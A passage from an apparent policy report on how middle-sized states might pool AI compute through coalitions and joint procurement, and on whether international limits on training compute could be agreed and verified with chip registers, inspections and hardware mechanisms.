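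The coalition would not need a central organisation. Governments could speed up their reviews of one another's investments and accept one another's safety tests. They could also agree on taxes so that members did not outbid one another for the same data centres. Washington might give members easier access to chips and negotiate the terms with them, instead of imposing terms as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule.

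This plan is easier to carry out than one for a joint developer, because private companies already want to build and would provide most of the money. But it would give its members more compute without much more independence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want it to tie allies to American technology, and the data centres would mostly contain American chips.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A data centre in Canada or Norway would not have restored access. Coalition members would have better protection if they got written guarantees in return for their land and power.

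### Buying together and dividing the work

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which states share the parts of AI that need scale and keep national control over how they use it. They might share large training runs, testing and some datasets. Japan would contribute robotics and precision engineering, South Korea would contribute memory and electronics, and Europe would provide finance and large industrial customers.

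The coalition would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. It could not beat China on price, since China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But a country may not want a Chinese or American company to control its power grid, however cheap the system is.

Governments would support these products mainly by buying them. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. If they spent 1 percent of that on AI systems from coalition members, suppliers would receive €20 billion a year, twice the public money available for all the gigafactories. A company with a firm order can also borrow against it before its product is ready. European governments would open their tenders to Japanese and Korean companies, and Japan and South Korea would open theirs to European companies.

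This spending would not need a new EU tax or loan, but a hospital that had to buy from a coalition supplier might pay more or get a worse system. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings wants governments to use the national security exceptions to these rules, but other countries could challenge this.

Joint buying is less promising for chips. Large orders usually get discounts, but five American companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. A group of middle-sized states would be a small customer by comparison. They could keep a joint stockpile in case of a short supply interruption, though it would lose value as newer chips came out.

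Japan already has a project that others could join. Noetra, which has 44 investors, is using Japanese data to develop models for robots and industry. It aims to finish its main robotics model around 2030. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it too will depend on American export policy.

Europe and the Gulf could each supply what the other needs. Jesse Marks points out in AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* that Gulf states have money and energy but need customers they can serve under US chip rules. European AI companies need compute and investors. In June 2026, the Emirati fund MGX, Mistral and France's public investment bank announced plans for up to three gigawatts of data centres across France. In September, the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany, including about one gigawatt of data centres.

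If these sites open, Europe will get more compute and the UAE will have assets farther from Iranian missiles. But Europe will depend on Emirati investors as well as American chips.

### What exists so far

The most developed example of pooling is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion. Canada agreed to join on 30 October 2026 (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canadian researchers and start-ups will be able to use Jupiter and other machines (Loupia, 2026, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*).

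The EU and Canada announced many other technology plans at the same summit. Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that only three of the summit's plans had moved beyond proposals. The other two were a digital trade deal and an agreement between competition authorities.

Canada and Germany also have a Sovereign Technology Alliance. Their ministers discussed expanding it in November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). The two governments have so far put most of their joint effort into two organisations. In September, they promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, which is trying to develop a safer kind of advanced AI (LawZero, 2026). The same day, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement,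 Potter reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026).

Canada is putting far more money into Cohere than Germany is. Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Germany is buying a stake with special rights for a symbolic one euro. *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a German news agency report, suggests that this may be only a first step. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that Cohere's whole funding round could reach $7 billion. That is about 5 percent of the average amount each of the five big American companies will invest in 2026.

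Pax Silica, the American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, is larger but looser. It had 24 members by June 2026, and 35 countries had endorsed a related statement on AI, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

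The sums involved are modest. The United States has announced $50 million for a logistics project in Panama, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund whose financing is still unclear. Spent entirely on H100s at their launch price, that fund would buy about 7,400.

### Why partners might leave

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why groups often fail to pay for things that would benefit all their members. Suppose ten states want to build a $20 billion cluster, about the price that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. Access is worth $3 billion to each state, and they split the cost equally.

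| Members | Each pays | Each gains after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 8 | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 7 | $2.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 6 | $3.3 billion | −$0.3 billion |

If the group publishes its models and outsiders benefit as much as members, a state gains $3 billion if it lets the others pay but only $1 billion if it joins. Members can prevent this free-riding by limiting access to those who contribute, as Brookings recommends.

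That rule does not stop a great power from offering a member a better deal. If Washington offers a state a deal worth $1.5 billion, the state gains more by accepting it and leaving than by staying. Each departure raises the cost for the remaining members, who would lose money after the fourth. Washington or Beijing could therefore break up the group by winning over four of its ten members.

Washington may already be discouraging rival groups. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had endorsed the American AI statement. It told them they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems to be aimed at an AI organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which has also signed up to Pax Silica. But Brookings points out that the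 wording could also cover a group of middle-sized states. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

Partners also have to agree on where to put the chips, and every government wants to host them. Abecassis and colleagues recommend fewer sites than members, because researchers work better together and large training runs are more efficient in one place. The EU's plan for up to seven gigafactories satisfies more governments but spreads the chips more thinly.

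Funding is also difficult. Brookings estimates that its plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide only tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but every member state must agree to changes in its long-term budget.

Rules for sharing computing time matter most when chips are scarce. EuroHPC ties the EU's share of time on each supercomputer to its share of the purchase cost, and the host country and its partners control the rest. A joint AI cluster could use a similar rule and guarantee a minimum amount of time for each member's hospitals and security services, since a host might otherwise put its own users first in a crisis.

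Pooling compute also can't protect members from a problem that affects them all at once. If a storm cut power to a data centre in Finland, the country's partners could lend it capacity, but if the United States stopped selling chips to the whole group, no member would have much to spare.

### The Airbus comparison

Supporters of joint AI projects often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker. French and German companies founded it in 1970 to compete with American manufacturers that none of them could match alone. Airbus also had trouble with partners. Britain's government had withdrawn in 1969, though a British company stayed to build the wings, and Britain rejoined as a partner ten years later.

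Airbus also relied on American technology. Its first airliner, the A300, used engines that General Electric willingly sold it. This suggests that a joint AI developer could succeed with Nvidia's chips, as long as the US government allowed the sales.

Brookings attributes Airbus's success to having a company responsible for delivering aircraft, money to build them, and airlines that placed binding orders. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud providers, which had many members and working groups but little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product. Gaia-X never produced a serious competitor to the American hyperscalers. EuroHPC is closer to Airbus because it buys and runs supercomputers, while Pax Silica's working groups are closer to Gaia-X.

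The comparison is weaker on how long governments can wait for success. Airbus went more than a year in the 1970s without selling an aircraft, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. The governments backing it could wait because an airliner design can keep selling for decades. An AI model may be out of date within a year, and its users can switch to a free one.

A joint AI project therefore needs customers who will stay with it while it catches up, so binding public orders matter more than they did for Airbus. It also needs few enough partners to decide quickly. Brookings suggests starting with a small group of governments and companies around Noetra and adding members later. Liu also favours small coalitions of countries that trust one another and have complementary strengths.

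## Could states agree to limit compute and check compliance?

States that can't match American compute, alone or together, could instead seek an agreement that limits compute for everyone. No such agreement exists yet, but one could limit the size of training runs, the number of chips a country or company holds, or what people use the chips for.

A limit on training runs would target frontier models most directly. It could forbid any run above a set number of operations without restricting smaller models or everyday services. But inspectors could not count the operations afterward, so they would have to find out what thousands of chips had been doing for months.

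Chips are easier to count, but the same chips can train a model or run it. By the earlier estimate, light use of AI by 50 million people takes about 7,700 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could also complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under six weeks. A limit on chips low enough to prevent that run would leave the country with too few for ordinary AI services.

An agreement on uses might, for example, forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons. States could sign it without giving up any chips, but it would be the hardest kind to check, because a forbidden use may look the same as a permitted one from outside the data centre. It looks more practical to count chips to find the largest sites, and then examine training only there, than to rely on any one limit.

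### Which checks already exist

Ansari describes 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rates how close each is to use. The table shows nine of them. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, so secret research may be further along.

| Mechanism | What it could do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Show who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
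| Power monitoring | Reveal large sites and their rough size | Usable now |
| Site inspections | Confirm that declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Chip register | Track each chip from factory to disposal | Needs engineering |
| Location checks by software | Show that a chip is within a certain distance | Needs engineering |
| Meter inside the chip | Count operations | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | Confirm what a training run did | No working prototype |
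| Off-switch inside the chip | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | No working prototype |
| Joint control of training | Require several governments' consent to start a run | Idea only |

#### Finding and counting chips

Cloud records cover only rented chips, so an agreement would also need a register of chips that companies and governments own. Inspectors could compare the register with what they found on site. They would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a state has tampered with 1 percent of the 100,000 chips at a site. If inspectors test 300 at random, and their test works, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

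1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, and electricity meters can show its demand, but neither can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

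Even at 95 percent accuracy, the software would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 sites were training AI and it classified 95 percent of each group correctly, it would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the 980 that weren't. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look first, but not to accuse anyone.

#### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds.

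A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a poor connection. The check also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another computer, so it depends on how well the chip protects the key.

The H100 already has a protected area that could hold such a key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is about the launch price of 30 H100s, which makes location checks one of the cheapest ways to detect smuggling, though they would not reveal what the chip was doing.

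#### Looking inside a training run

States could check compliance with a meter in each chip. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to alter them. One proposed design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each circuit would need regular permission to keep working, so the design could also serve as an off-switch.

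In proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights during training, with a record of the data used between them. An inspector picks a few of the intervals between copies, repeats the training and checks that the results match. To protect the developer's secrets, both sides could do this on a neutral cluster they trust. The method could confirm a declared run, but inspectors would still need chip counts to find an undeclared one.

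Chips can also run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and certify facts about it without revealing the program or its data. The version Ansari reviewed works on one AI chip at a time, while frontier training uses tens of thousands.

A limit on operations would depend on these immature mechanisms more than a limit on chips or sites, which states could check with inspections and power monitoring. Both methods are usable now, and Ansari rates both as well suited to a treaty. States that want an agreement soon therefore have a reason to accept a limit on chips or sites, though it is cruder.

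### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act regulates models using a compute threshold, without requiring any new hardware. It allows training runs above 10^25 operations, but developers must test the resulting models for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which can investigate and seek fines. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

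Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate whether it crosses the line, using the earlier formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

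6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25

This model is above the EU threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could train it in about 52 days. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, at roughly 10^25 FLOP, is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error in the reported figures could change whether the presumption applies.

Other thresholds are higher or work differently. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. South Korea also uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

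Developers could stay below a threshold in several ways. They could train a large model, never release it, and use distillation to make a smaller one for sale. They could also divide the training between cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations and could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Cloud companies would have to share customer records to notice such a split.

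### What have middle-sized states enacted?

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU. They collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and sorted their provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

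Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. South Africa has no provisions in any area, and Chile and Nigeria have only bills.

Very little of this binds the companies that build frontier models. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, apply to a model's developer. (The study's abstract says that only the EU has such a duty, but its detailed count includes South Korea's.) Only the EU has a binding duty in force for developers to report serious incidents.

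Most of the rules apply to companies and public bodies that use AI, often through regulators that already supervised them. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for example, tells financial companies how to check their AI suppliers. Of the 136 testing provisions, 90 let organisations assess themselves.

Many governments have built expertise in AI before imposing duties on developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but developers choose which models to submit, and the institute can't order changes. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

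None of these jurisdictions has anything close to an international limit on compute. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. None takes effect at a defined level of capability. More than half don't specify who should monitor for violations.

The study leaves out military and national security rules, which an international limit would probably have to cover, and anything after 30 July 2026. It defines its categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well but can't explain why so few provisions elsewhere are binding.

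Even the EU's influence on American developers is disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documents for Europe. The opposing view is that many of the EU's safety measures change the model itself, so a developer that follows them in Europe will probably follow them elsewhere. This second view is more plausible for safety training than for paperwork. Under either view, the EU has no control over models that a company never offers there.

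### What have the United States and China agreed?

A limit on frontier compute would have little effect unless the United States and China joined it. Talks between the two countries made some progress in autumn 2026, but they have not agreed to limit compute.

| Subject | What exists |
|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Written commitment, September |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Written commitment, September |
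| Basic "guardrails" for AI | Reported agreement without published details, November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, November |
| Limits on chips or training | Nothing |

The written commitments come from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House published almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

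The United States and China were due to hold their AI dialogue in November. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched it (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safety rules. The Chinese state news agency's more cautious account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says that Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It attributes these calls to Xi alone and doesn't mention military AI.

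Bessent made the claim about military AI on CNBC the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later refers only to "major" operations. The narrower version might let a drone choose its own targets once a human had approved the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Inspecting data centres wouldn't help much to verify compliance, since it can't show whether an officer considered a decision or just pressed a button.

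Trump also opposed global AI regulation at the summit (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The dispute over chip exports remains unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, which is hard to reconcile with limiting their training runs. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

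The incident channel could still reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, even without limits on compute, but it is weak evidence that limits will follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until nine years later.

### Would a limit last?

Better algorithms will weaken any fixed limit on training compute. The hypothetical model above took 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If the compute needed for the same abilities falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, a developer could match that model with less than 10^25 operations after about seven months. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, this would take about three months.

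Whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as training runs grow, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10^26 operations. They have to lower it if it is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, because training a model with that ability takes less compute over time. An ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^24 in 12 to 28 months at the same two rates. About 1,000 H100s could do that much training in a month, so the limit would then apply to clusters at universities and ordinary businesses.

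Supporters of limits can reply that a delay is worth having because it would give developers time to make models safer and everyone else time to prepare. States could also use compute only to decide which models to test, and base the strictest rules on the test results. The EU could already do this to some extent, because it can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than training compute. Governments would then have to agree on what counts as a dangerous result, which the twenty jurisdictions have barely begun to do.

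Inference creates another gap, because a limit on training doesn't cover the extra computing that a finished model uses to solve harder problems. A limit on chips would cover this computing too, at least in large data centres. Inspectors couldn't check every phone and laptop, and few people would accept such checks.

A limit on training could still slow the progress of models that run on those devices, because many of these models are distilled from larger ones. It wouldn't help with models that people have already downloaded, and some small models may be dangerous without further improvement. An agreement would therefore control new abilities at the frontier much better than abilities that available models already have.

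Developers might also spread training across many small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one case, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The method cannot yet replace a frontier data centre, but if an agreement provided for monitoring only single sites, people would have a reason to improve it.

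Time is short for hardware-based checks in particular. On the timetable given earlier, meters might not be common until 2032 to 2034, and Ansari estimates that chip production will stay concentrated enough to impose them only until some time between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough. Chips already in use would have no meters, so an early agreement would need inspections anyway.

### Secrecy and exclusion

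Inspections could reveal military plans, customers' data or a company's training methods. Governments would be especially reluctant to admit inspectors to sites that rivals have threatened to sabotage. Existing arms control systems partly address these problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines records of nuclear material with visits, cameras and samples. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another.

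AI inspectors could start by counting chips without looking at any software. They would need more access only to check a training run, and a neutral cluster or a trusted execution environment might limit what they learned. Ansari argues that more privacy generally means weaker verification. The two sides would have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. A state that might gain a decisive advantage from one secret training run will demand much stricter checks than one that only wants to slow a commercial race.

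Chips don't have to be tamper-proof for states to check compliance. A company may be able to alter software, and a government laboratory could cut into a chip and change its circuits, but neither could easily do this to thousands of chips without leaving traces. The more serious danger is a hidden flaw that a government inserts during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it. China and the United States would each have good reason to worry about such flaws in the other's chips.

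States with little compute object on different grounds, because a limit could make their position permanent. If governments froze chip numbers at roughly today's shares, the United States would keep more than 70 percent of AI compute, and all countries besides the United States and China would share less than a fifth. Off-switches would worsen the inequality if Washington controlled them. The IAEA, by comparison, can't shut down a member's reactor remotely.

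A cap on the size of training runs would be fairer than a freeze on chips. If every developer had to stay below 10^25 operations, a middle-sized state could reach the cap with 10,000 H100s in about a month. The leaders would give up the most, so the proposal would appeal to smaller states, but Washington would be hard to persuade. The leaders would still have a large advantage in inference, since the rule would not limit how many copies of a model they ran.

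Another possible bargain would follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee its members access to chips and models for hospitals, schools and research. But this would depend on suppliers honouring the guarantee, and the nuclear treaty's long disputes over disarmament give smaller states reason to want firm dates. Several governments could also share control of any off-switch so that no country could use it alone, though nobody has worked out the details.

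### What smaller states could contribute

Host countries such as the UAE or Malaysia can inspect data centres on their own territory, and could make regular inspections a condition of building there. A country that did this alone might lose projects to others, so hosts would do better to adopt the same rules together. They could learn from the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments set common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a treaty. Its methods would suit cloud companies because they can identify their customers much as banks do.

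Suppliers have information that would be hard to get elsewhere. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so sales records from SK Hynix and Samsung could help inspectors check how many chips a designer had produced. ASML knows where its lithography machines are because it maintains them, and Taiwan could register chips as they leave the factory. Giving inspectors these records would cost a supplier less than cutting off a customer, although it would have to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would learn less about China from the records as it made more of its own memory and machines.

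Smaller states could also provide inspectors and the neutral cluster for checking training runs. Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore already have AI testing institutes whose staff could help. Washington and Beijing might each reject inspectors from the other's close allies, so a joint team would need members whom both trusted. China might also distrust a cluster full of American chips.

Ansari expects governance to develop from domestic rules to bilateral deals and then to a treaty, and sees the same sequence in the history of nuclear weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which grew out of an Irish resolution at the United Nations, opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles. Smaller states could therefore start on shared chip registers and inspection methods before the United States and China agree on anything. The registers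 and inspections would also help these states enforce their own laws, even if a treaty never came.
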